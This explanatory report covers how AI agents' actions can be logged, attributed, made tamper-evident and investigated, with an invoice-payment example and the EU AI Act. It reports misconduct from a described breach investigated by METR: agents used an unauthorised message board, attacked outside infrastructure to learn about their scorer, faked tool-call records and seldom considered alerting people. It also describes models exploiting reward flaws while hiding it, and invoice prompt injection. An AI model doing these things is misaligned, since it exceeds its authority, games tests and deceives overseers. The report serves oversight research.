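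Observability and explainability also differ from auditability. Observability lets operators follow a running system, usually through dashboards and traces that help them fix bugs. A dashboard might show that the invoice agent made 50 payments today without showing who approved them. Explainability concerns why a model produced a particular output. An auditor can establish that a payment broke the company's rules without knowing why the model chose that account number.

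### What an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five dimensions, each of which answers a question that an auditor would ask.

| Dimension | Question | Measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details recorded for each | The log shows a payment but no account number |
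| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the job's phases in the record; amount of activity missing | The log omits the returned payment that led to a retry |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle; time until a violation can be detected | The log doesn't show which account was on file that day |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable all the way to the principal; average length of the chain recovered | The log names the paying agent but not the agent that gave it the invoice |
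| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Level of protection against alteration; time needed to verify it | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Most dimensions need two measures because a record can be extensive and still be useless. If the invoice agent's log lists all 20 steps but gives only the name of each tool, nobody can reconstruct the payment from it. Similarly, a log that covers nine out of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

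Under policy checkability, there are three possible verdicts: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose an auditor wants to check whether a payment in March followed the rule "Pay only accounts in the supplier file". The auditor needs the account number that the agent paid and the number that was on file at the time. If the log contains only the number it paid, and the file has changed since, the auditor can't determine whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that leaving out one necessary field makes a rule uncheckable, however many events the log contains.

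Under their definition, an agent's run is auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on each dimension, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The definition also covers only rules that a program can check, such as "Pay each invoice once." A program usually can't check a rule like "Don't reveal anything that could identify a customer."

### A record of one payment

The following record would cover a correct payment of €4,200 to the chair firm.

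| Field | Entry | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Invoice agent 14, with the versions of its model, instructions and harness | Did the payment happen before or after the company changed the instructions? |
| Principal | The company's accounts department | For whom was the agent acting? |
| Delegated permission | Permit 88213: one payment of €4,200 to the account on file, valid from 10:02 to 10:12 | Was the agent allowed to make this payment, or only technically able to? |
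| Inputs and their origin | Invoice from an outside email address; order and supplier record from company staff; delivery note from the carrier; a hash of each | Did the account number come from the supplier file or from a stranger? |
| Tool call and parameters | Pay €4,200 to the account ending in 27, with the payment's unique key | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 6 of the rules: the order, delivery and account all match | Did a check approve the payment, or did no check run? |
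| Approval | None needed up to €10,000 | Did a person agree to the payment, and what did that person see? |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment, with its transaction number | Did any money move? |
| Time | Request at 10:04:11, bank's reply at 10:04:13 | Was the permit still valid, and did the checks come before the payment? |

The hash in the inputs row is a short code computed from a file, which lets an auditor confirm later that a stored copy is the one the agent read. From the recorded inputs, an investigator could see whether a misdirected payment followed an invoice with planted text or one with an outdated template. Each entry describes only one attempt, so a retry after a returned payment would require another entry. The log also needs a job number to link all the attempts to pay the same invoice.

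*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight fields. The record stores the action the model proposed separately from the action the software carried out. If the account numbers in the two actions differ, the fault lies in the software between the model and the bank. The record leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning may contain private or proprietary information and some providers prohibit customers from logging it.

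Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated injection attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the check on a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. They planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so real investigators may see a smaller benefit.

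The company also needs a record of changes to the agent itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank that wants to investigate a complaint about its mortgage assistant. The bank needs to know which model version and instructions were in use and who approved them, but that information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several software systems. The paper proposes recording approvals and exemptions in the same log as technical changes. The invoice company could then find out who set the €10,000 limit and which payments the agent made under it.

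### Who acted, and for whom

The quickest way to connect an agent to a bank is to give it a clerk's login. The bank's log will then list the agent's payments as the clerk's. If a payment is wrong, nobody can tell from the log which of them made it, and a clerk who didn't make it may be unable to prove that. The company also can't block the agent's access without locking out the clerk.

Giving the agent its own account solves only part of the problem. The log now identifies the agent, but it doesn't show who asked for the payment or what that person was entitled to request. An "on behalf of" credential supplies this information. It works as follows:

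1. The accounts department logs in to the company's identity service and authorises the agent to do a particular job.
2. The identity service issues a digital token that names the agent, the department, the permitted actions and an expiry time. It signs the token with a secret key that the agent doesn't have.
3. The agent presents the token with its payment request. The gateway to the bank checks the signature and confirms that the request is within the limits.
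4. The gateway records the token's number with the payment, so that an auditor can look up who gave the permission.

If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, the record has to show the hand-over too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each agent log who called it, which task the request belonged to, what permissions came with it and how it ended. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design also stores the hash of the entry in the requesting agent's log that led to the hand-over. An auditor can then follow a request from one company's log into another's, which could prevent disputes over who asked for what.

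A valid token identifies the principal an agent acts for, but not what led the agent to make a particular payment. If a hidden paragraph in an invoice misled the agent, the token would still correctly name the accounts department as its principal, and only the record of the agent's inputs would point to the fraudster. Nian and colleagues also distinguish between who may act and who caused an outcome, and they consider tracing the cause through several agents a largely unsolved problem.

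### Hash chains and outside anchors

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. For example, if a faulty gateway pays €4,200 to an account after the account check has failed, an auditor can detect whether an administrator later changed "failed" to "passed" in the log to hide the fault.

A hash function turns any data into a fixed-length code called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry stores the previous entry's hash and its own, which the software computes from the entry's content and the previous hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

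| Entry | Original content | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash after a complete rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice for €4,200, account ending in 52 | 0000 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Account check: failed | a41f | 7c20 | e95b |
| 3 | Paid €4,200 to account ending in 52 | 7c20 | 18d6 | 5b72 |
| 4 | Marked invoice as paid | 18d6 | f03a | c881 |

If the administrator changes only the word "failed", an auditor who recomputes entry 2's hash gets e95b, which doesn't match the stored 7c20. If the administrator also replaces entry 2's stored hash with e95b, the new hash doesn't match the previous hash stored in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash and breaks the link to entry 4.

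But the administrator can recompute everything from entry 2 onwards. The chain is then consistent despite the false entry, and nothing inside the log reveals the change. Digital signatures don't prevent this if he controls the signing key, because he can sign the new entries too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, acknowledges that a complete rewrite by a privileged insider can be detected only by comparing the log with something outside it.

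That outside reference is called an anchor. If the company had emailed the last hash, f03a, to its external auditor on the day of the payment, the auditor would notice that the rewritten log ends in c881. The administrator can still rewrite the log, but to go unnoticed he would also have to change the auditor's copy of the hash. The hash lets the auditor check that the log up to that point hasn't changed, without revealing the payments.

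An anchor also protects the end of the chain, which is its weakest point. Deleting the last entry breaks no links because no entry follows it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), another audit design, detected altered entries and forged signatures in a short test, but not deletions from the end, because it had no record of how long the chain should be.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine and missed the change to the last entry. Their full system detected all ten. It computes one combined hash for every 100 entries and publishes that hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The combined hash is built so that an auditor can check one entry using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries.

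The full system also detected when a company kept two different logs and showed each to a different auditor, because at most one log can match the public anchor. A hash chain alone detected none of these cases, since both logs can be internally consistent.

Based on measurements on a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the invoice agent's 20,000 steps a month, that would be about 46 cents or almost $1,400. With an anchor every 100 steps, someone could still rewrite the entries for the latest five invoices before the next anchor. The researchers say that simpler methods, such as a timestamping service, may be better when the parties already agree on whom to trust. The invoice company has an external auditor, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

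### Missing and false entries

An intact, anchored chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the last anchor, but not that the log was complete or that its entries were true when the software wrote them.

If the agent finds a bank password and makes a payment through a program of its own, the payment bypasses the gateway and never enters the log. The sequence numbers have no gap, because the software never assigned that payment a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest running the gateway on special hardware that can prove which program it is running, but they have not built this.

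Missing entries are less likely if only the gateway holds the bank login and it writes an entry before it sends a payment. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) applies this idea to a whole system of agents. The agents can only propose changes. A single component checks each proposal against fixed rules, decides whether to carry it out, and logs each decision exactly once, including refusals. Sterling proves mathematically that every decision inside this system is logged. The proof doesn't cover whether the surrounding software correctly records information from outside, such as a bank's reply.

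Comparing the log with the bank statement would reveal payments that bypassed the gateway or that the gateway failed to record. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, proposes a similar test. The test would restart components and cause outages while the agent works, then check whether every call that reached an outside system has a log entry. The target is 100 percent, but the developers had not yet run the test when they published the plan.

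False entries are harder to detect. If a supplier submits a forged delivery note, the log will preserve the forgery and the resulting decision that the goods had arrived. An agent that writes its own log could also invent tool calls, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in some transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. The gateway should therefore record what it sent to the bank and what came back, without relying on the model's description. If an attacker takes over the gateway, everything it writes from then on may be false, but the chain would still protect entries that the company had anchored before the takeover.

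### How large the gap is, and what closing it costs

To support their case, Nian and colleagues cite 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The findings come from *Agent Audit* (2026), a tool that examines an agent's code and configuration without running it. The tool rated 269 of the findings as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence category. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

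These numbers don't measure auditability directly. Nian and colleagues plausibly argue that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a tool that fails to check its input may still log every call correctly. The number of real vulnerabilities is also uncertain. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that a problem found by reading code may never arise when the agent runs. When Nian and colleagues scanned the personal assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the scanner, it automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions.

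Their evidence on delay is more direct. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call and checks it against the rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed entry in a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A call to a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds. Twenty steps by the invoice agent would take about a sixth of a second longer in total.

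False alarms would burden the company more than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set but also wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 240 of the invoice agent's 20,000 steps a month, and a clerk would have to deal with many of them. Rules written for invoices might do better.

Bindschaedler and colleagues report a median of about 48 microseconds per event for their flight recorder, compared with about 20 microseconds for plain logging. Aegis takes far longer, 8.3 milliseconds, but it also sends each call to a separate service and evaluates it. Preparing an anchor takes about 30 milliseconds, though the software could do this in the background. Each event uses 512 bytes, so the invoice agent would produce about 10 megabytes of records a month, not counting copies of the invoices.

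Both groups tested their own software. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly artificial workloads, plus 38 events from real coding sessions. Neither group has shown an auditor using its system to reach a verdict on a real deployment. Their results are strong evidence that recording an agent's actions needn't slow it down, but give little indication of how much work it takes to collect the right fields from a company's existing systems.

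### Secrets in the log

Adding detail to a log makes it more useful to auditors, but also to thieves. A full copy of every prompt would contain the bank details of every supplier that sent an invoice, the home addresses of freelancers and any password that a tool returned. The company might restrict access to its supplier file but leave the same information in a log that every software engineer can read. Logs can also preserve planted instructions, which could mislead a model that the company later uses to search the logs.

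The company can reduce the risk by never logging passwords and by storing sensitive content separately from the chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the chain contains hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time, and the software encrypts the content with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. But the software derives these keys from a key shared by a group of events, so anyone who obtains the shared key can read the whole group.

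A log that nobody may alter can still allow personal data to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* computes each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the content, but not from the encrypted content, so the company can erase the content and still verify the chain. An auditor could see that the agent made a payment in March and that a rule allowed it, but could no longer read the invoice. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose erasing data by destroying keys, but caution that whether this satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

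Erasing data also means that some questions can no longer be answered. If the company deletes an invoice after six months and a supplier complains in the seventh, the company can use the hash to check whether someone else's copy is genuine, but it can't recover the original from the hash. Nian and colleagues leave open how much detail a company can remove and still have a record good enough for an audit.

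### The EU's record-keeping duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. The law specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. For these systems, the *Article 12* summary lists the time of use, the database searched, the matching data and the person who verified the result.

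The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the covered uses. An agent that screened job applicants would therefore be covered. The invoice agent would probably fall outside the duty because paying supplier invoices is not a listed use. Accounting rules would still require the company to keep its invoices. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that the duty doesn't automatically extend to a tool, such as a coding agent, that is used to develop another product.

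Article 12 sets a requirement for system design, and other articles cover keeping the logs. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding compliance gaps, checks for the six-month minimum retention period under Article 19. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs too.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that would check compliance. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions has applied since August 2026. For more than a year, a rejected applicant may therefore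 be entitled to an explanation from a company whose system doesn't yet have to keep the logs that could support one.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is broad enough to cover agents, but it doesn't mention tool calls, delegation or how to link the logs of several agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires results such as traceability but leaves the technical design open. The paper also finds that the Act and other official frameworks assume one application handling one transaction. The Act doesn't require hash chains or anchors, so an ordinary log that an administrator can edit might satisfy Article 12.

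A chain of agents can leave each organisation with only part of the evidence. Suppose one supplier's agent reads job applications, another's ranks the candidates and the employer's own agent sends the rejections. Each may keep a log, but *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log in such a system contains the complete decision. Without a shared job number, an auditor may be unable to match entries across the logs. *Right to History* (2026) notes that agents running on personal computers may have no central provider to keep the log, and that the user has to fill every role the Act assigns.

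Even a complete log may not show that a person could have stepped in. The Act separately requires that people can oversee high-risk systems during use, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can meet part of the recording duty without providing evidence of that oversight. If the employer's log shows only "rejection approved" and a manager's name, nobody can tell whether the manager saw the application, how long she had to decide or whether she could have stopped the email.

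## Reconstructing what happened and why

Suppose the company has a complete record of the wrong €4,200 payment, with every input, tool call and reply, and an outside anchor shows that nobody has altered it. An investigator can see from the record that the agent opened the invoice, looked up the supplier, found two different account numbers and paid the one that wasn't on file. Finding which step or input caused the mistake is harder, because a suspicious email in the record may have made no difference. Determining why the agent chose that account is harder still, because different reasons can lead to the same tool calls.

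Part of the difficulty, according to Nian and colleagues, is that logs list what each step did but not which earlier material it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connections. When the invoice agent pays, its prompt contains the email, the attachment and the results of about fifteen steps, and the account number could have come from several of them.

### Finding the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the mistake that caused a task to fail by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, human annotators marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. Models searched the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step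 until they found an error, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was about 54 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step.

In TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the location and type of every error in 148 logs from research and software tasks. The best model scored 11 percent at identifying both.

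Both results come from models that are now far behind the best, so current models probably do better. A later method, DeFA (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), works out which events depended on which and traces those dependencies backwards from the failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that DeFA outperformed the methods it was compared with on Who&When at identifying both the agent and the step responsible. But it still has to infer the dependencies from the log.

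Some of the low scores may also reflect real ambiguity about where a failure began. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repaired security flaws in software. When a repair passed the functional tests but left the software vulnerable, the mistake rarely began at the step where the agent edited the code. Judges agreed more about the kind of mistake than about when it happened, and they agreed least when the log kept only the final file. The invoice agent's error could similarly have begun when it accepted the email's claim, when it compared the account numbers or when it drafted the payment. Correcting any of these steps would have saved the money, so calling the earliest one "decisive" is partly a convention.

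### What existing logs leave out

Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) used software to check existing agent logs against rules about the order of events. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded timestamps. So for a rule such as "payments above €10,000 need earlier approval", the software could do little more than flag every payment of that size. Its general rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

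Shah and Kathrotia propose making a record whenever the harness moves information from one place to another. They list eight such transfers, including reading a web page into the prompt, condensing a long history, saving something to long-term memory and handing a task to another agent. Each record includes the information's source, the trust level the harness assigns it, the transfer's input and output, the approvals in force and any checks that ran. An investigator could use these records to trace, for example, the account number in a payment back to the email that supplied it.

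The records would also show when information was lost from the agent's prompt, which a log of tool calls would miss. Suppose the harness condenses the invoice agent's history and the summary omits the rule "pay only accounts on file". The tool log would show the wrong payment, but not that the rule had disappeared from the prompt two steps earlier. In a study the paper cites, tools for condensing histories kept only 17 percent of users' constraints on average.

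To test the proposal, the researchers built a harness component that makes these records and put it through 240 controlled runs. Half of the runs were normal, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as an old approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs in which it identified the right step |
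|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Records of all eight transfers | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Information about where each piece of text came from helped the system most. Without it, the system found the right step in 48.3 percent of faulty runs, down from 98.3 percent. The simple checks took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds per transfer, but checking whether a reworded summary still contains a rule requires another model call.

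The same researchers chose the faults and designed the records to expose them, so a high score was likely. The test is good evidence that these fields can locate such faults, but it doesn't show how many real failures are of these six kinds. The researchers acknowledge that the system still needs testing on live agents.

### Running the job again

Replay gives more direct evidence of what caused a failure. An investigator runs the agent again in a copy of its environment, with no connection to the real bank, then changes one input and compares the results.

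Suppose the fraudster sent an email claiming that the chair firm had changed banks, then an altered invoice a day later, and the agent read both. The company reruns the job ten times with the email and ten times without it. The agent makes the wrong payment in nine of the runs with the email and in one of the runs without it.

If the email made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in 900 such experiments. The company can therefore be confident that the email makes wrong payments more likely, but less confident that it caused this particular one, because the agent sometimes pays the wrong account without it. If the measured rates are right, the chance that the email was necessary for the wrong payment is at least (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 89 percent. But with only ten runs, the true failure rate with the email could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent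 to nearly 100 percent.

Replaying the run without the email doesn't show which part of the email mattered. To find out, the company could keep the new account number in the email but delete the sentence telling the payment system to use it. If the wrong payments stopped, the model had probably been following that instruction. If they continued, it may have been mixing up the account numbers. Replay can also make an input that mattered look irrelevant. If the invoice contained the same planted sentence, removing the email would change little, because the invoice alone would mislead the agent.

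The same method can locate a faulty step. Suppose that in the one failed run without the email, the agent wrote the printed number in its notes as the supplier's account. The company could restart the job ten times from just before that note and ten times from just after. If one run failed in the first set and nine in the second, the note would probably be where the original run went wrong. Wang, Liao and Wu (2026) took a similar approach with agents that diagnose faults in software services. They divided the diagnosis into four logged stages, which let them find the stage that had failed and restart from there with a correction.

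A fair replay needs the same model, harness and data as the original run, including the supplier file as it stood that day. Recorded replies from the company's systems may not be enough, because the agent may request a document that it didn't request the first time. The log would have no reply to that request, so the company needs working copies of those systems.

A model's decision can depend on more than the text it is given. To save time, the servers that run models store intermediate calculations from earlier text. Zhang and Yang (2026) studied cases in which the harness had cancelled some steps and removed them from the prompt, but the server had kept the calculations for them. Shah and Kathrotia report that these leftover calculations changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every changed decision.

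### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. They generate this text much as they generate any other, and it may leave out what determined their choice. If the invoice agent wrote "supplier has changed banks, use the new account", an investigator who took this as its reason for the payment could be wrong.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic used a form of replay to test whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then examined the cases where a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. An accurate account of the reasoning in those cases would have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In another experiment,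 the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

If the invoice agent's reasoning doesn't mention the suspect email, that is therefore only weak evidence that the email played no part. An explicit statement in the reasoning is more useful, especially if it predicts what the agent does next. The 2025 experiments used fairly short questions, though. On a job that takes days, a model may need to write down its plans to carry them out, which would make its reasoning more informative.

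The Hugging Face breach provides some evidence of this. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents often wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of the transcripts found no agent planning to falsify its reasoning, although many tried to falsify the record of their tool calls. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on models' reasoning may have contributed. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor, so future investigators may not be able to rely on such open statements.

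### How METR investigated the breach

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They also had a copy of the main message board that about 1,200 agents had used without permission to exchange information. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

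The copy of the message board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After joining the fragments, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files. Many messages made no sense on their own, so the investigators searched the transcripts for the agents that had written and read them, and used the surrounding text to work out what each one meant.

Tracing messages also revealed how much evidence was missing. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of these. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

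OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more. They did not learn that agents had successfully faked tool calls until they had this fuller set. The invoice company's auditor could use the same test by picking payments at random from the bank statement and looking for each one in the agent's log.

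The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators found places where an agent happened to see the current time and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test mostly covered stretches with many known times, so errors may be larger where known times were sparse.

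Most transcripts were too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators read selected passages to check it.

The AI analysts made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were themselves running on Sol. METR found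 no specific lie in the analysis but doesn't rule one out. It says it is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand.

### What METR concluded about motive

The investigators had Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave. The "scorer" in the table is the software that decided whether an agent had passed its test.

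| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software that the test told it to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

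Sol classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main reason for about 30. The two are hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt might also reveal how the scorer worked. This may explain why Fortune reported that the agents were looking for answers. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and it concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning about the scorer.

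Other evidence supports that conclusion. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving their tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, and they discussed the problem at length on the message board. Many were also convinced that their tasks were impossible. They therefore had little use for stolen answers and good reason to find out how the scorer worked.

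A tendency to complete the assigned task doesn't explain everything the agents did. Because the results might help other agents, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some settings, which might explain this, but the investigation didn't cover training. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

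### What METR could not establish

METR argues that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had such a task, and they came across the means of communicating during that search. Investigators couldn't replay the breach, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so that even its own researchers couldn't use it. They therefore couldn't give the same agents solvable tasks to see whether the attack still happened, or test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

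The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

The record of events still had gaps. The faked tool calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed at least one case they knew about and might also have missed more skilful fakes. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down, but don't know why, or whether the agents would otherwise have found a way to pass their tests.

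METR also discloses that it knew harsh findings could discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators again, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

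## Why greater capability does not settle whether to trust an agent

An investigation like METR's begins after the damage is done. A company has to decide in advance whether its agent may act without anyone checking each step, and the easiest evidence to find is the benchmark score of the underlying model. The argument against relying on that score has four premises:

1. To let an agent work without review, a company must know how often and how badly it fails in the actual setting, including under attack, and must be able to detect and correct its failures.
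2. Capability scores measure average success on test tasks.
3. A higher score alone therefore doesn't supply that knowledge.
4. A more capable agent gets more access and longer tasks, so each remaining failure can cost more.

If the four premises hold, a more capable model isn't by itself a reason to stop checking the agent's work. Each premise is open to objections, some of which narrow the conclusion.

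### Would a perfect agent need a separate test?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that capability brings reliability with it, but only at the limit of perfect accuracy. An agent that completes every task correctly gives the same result every time, and it can report full confidence without ever being wrong. They compare such an agent to a program that sorts people into categories. If the program never makes a mistake, it is also perfectly fair to every group, but that does not help in judging a program that does make mistakes.

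They expect agents to stay well short of the limit, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. That reasoning is less convincing for a fixed job. Supplier invoices don't get harder every year, so an agent could become nearly perfect at paying them while still failing half of the newest research tasks. If it handled 99.99 percent of a company's invoices correctly, it would fail on one in 10,000, however erratic those failures were. But to learn that figure, the company would have to test the agent on its own invoices, as the first premise requires. A score also covers only what the test checks, so an agent can get full marks for a run in which it broke a rule.

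Newer models are more capable, break fewer rules and are better calibrated, and the most capable models from each developer had the best compliance scores in the Princeton study. A capability score is therefore some evidence of reliability, and a company that knew nothing else about two models should usually choose the one with the higher score. But capability alone isn't enough, because a company can't infer its own agent's failure rate from a tendency across 15 models. Consistency also barely improved over two years, even as capability rose.

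A good reliability score doesn't settle whether to trust an agent either, because an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user doesn't want. Rabanser and colleagues warn that organisations could use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early.

### People are fallible too

Companies already delegate work to people without knowing how often they fail. A clerk makes mistakes, can fall for a fraud and can't always explain a decision. It seems unfair to demand more of an AI agent.

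This objection changes the standard from perfection to doing better than the arrangement the agent replaces. If the company's clerks misdirect 1 percent of payments, the company can check about 300 invoices to show that the agent does better. It would have to check far more to show that the agent almost never fails.

Companies can predict a clerk's performance better than an agent's. A clerk who reads typed invoices well can usually read scanned ones, but an agent may succeed on every typed invoice and fail on every scan. A flaw in a popular model also affects every company that uses it, whereas one clerk's blind spot mostly affects one employer. And a clerk who steals risks prison, which an agent does not. Even so, companies don't trust clerks completely, so they have a second person approve each new supplier. The argument here is that agents should also work independently within such controls.

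When software can easily check an agent's work, verification can also replace trust. If code compares every account number with the supplier file, the company doesn't need to know how often the model gets the number wrong. The company still has to know which errors the check misses, and to decide whether to trust the invoice agent with work that software can't check, such as judging whether a new supplier is genuine.

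Insurance would turn an uncertain loss into a fixed premium, but someone still has to estimate the agent's failure rate to set that premium, and methods for pricing agents' failures are at an early stage. A payout also can't make a leaked supplier file confidential again.

### More access, larger losses

A better model doesn't force a company to grant more access. If the €10,000 limit stays in place and the new model makes half as many errors of the same size, the company's losses halve. The fourth premise therefore describes what organisations tend to do, and it fails for one that keeps its limits fixed. Stein found that the use of tools that let agents change something grew sharply while models were improving quickly, which is some evidence of the tendency.

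The expected loss per payment is the failure rate multiplied by the average cost of a failure. Suppose a new model fails one-tenth as often, and the company responds by raising the payment limit from €10,000 to €200,000. If a failure costs the full limit, the expected loss doubles. If the company raises the limit only to €50,000, the expected loss halves. A company can give a better agent more to do and still reduce its expected loss, but it needs to know the failure rate to tell whether it has.

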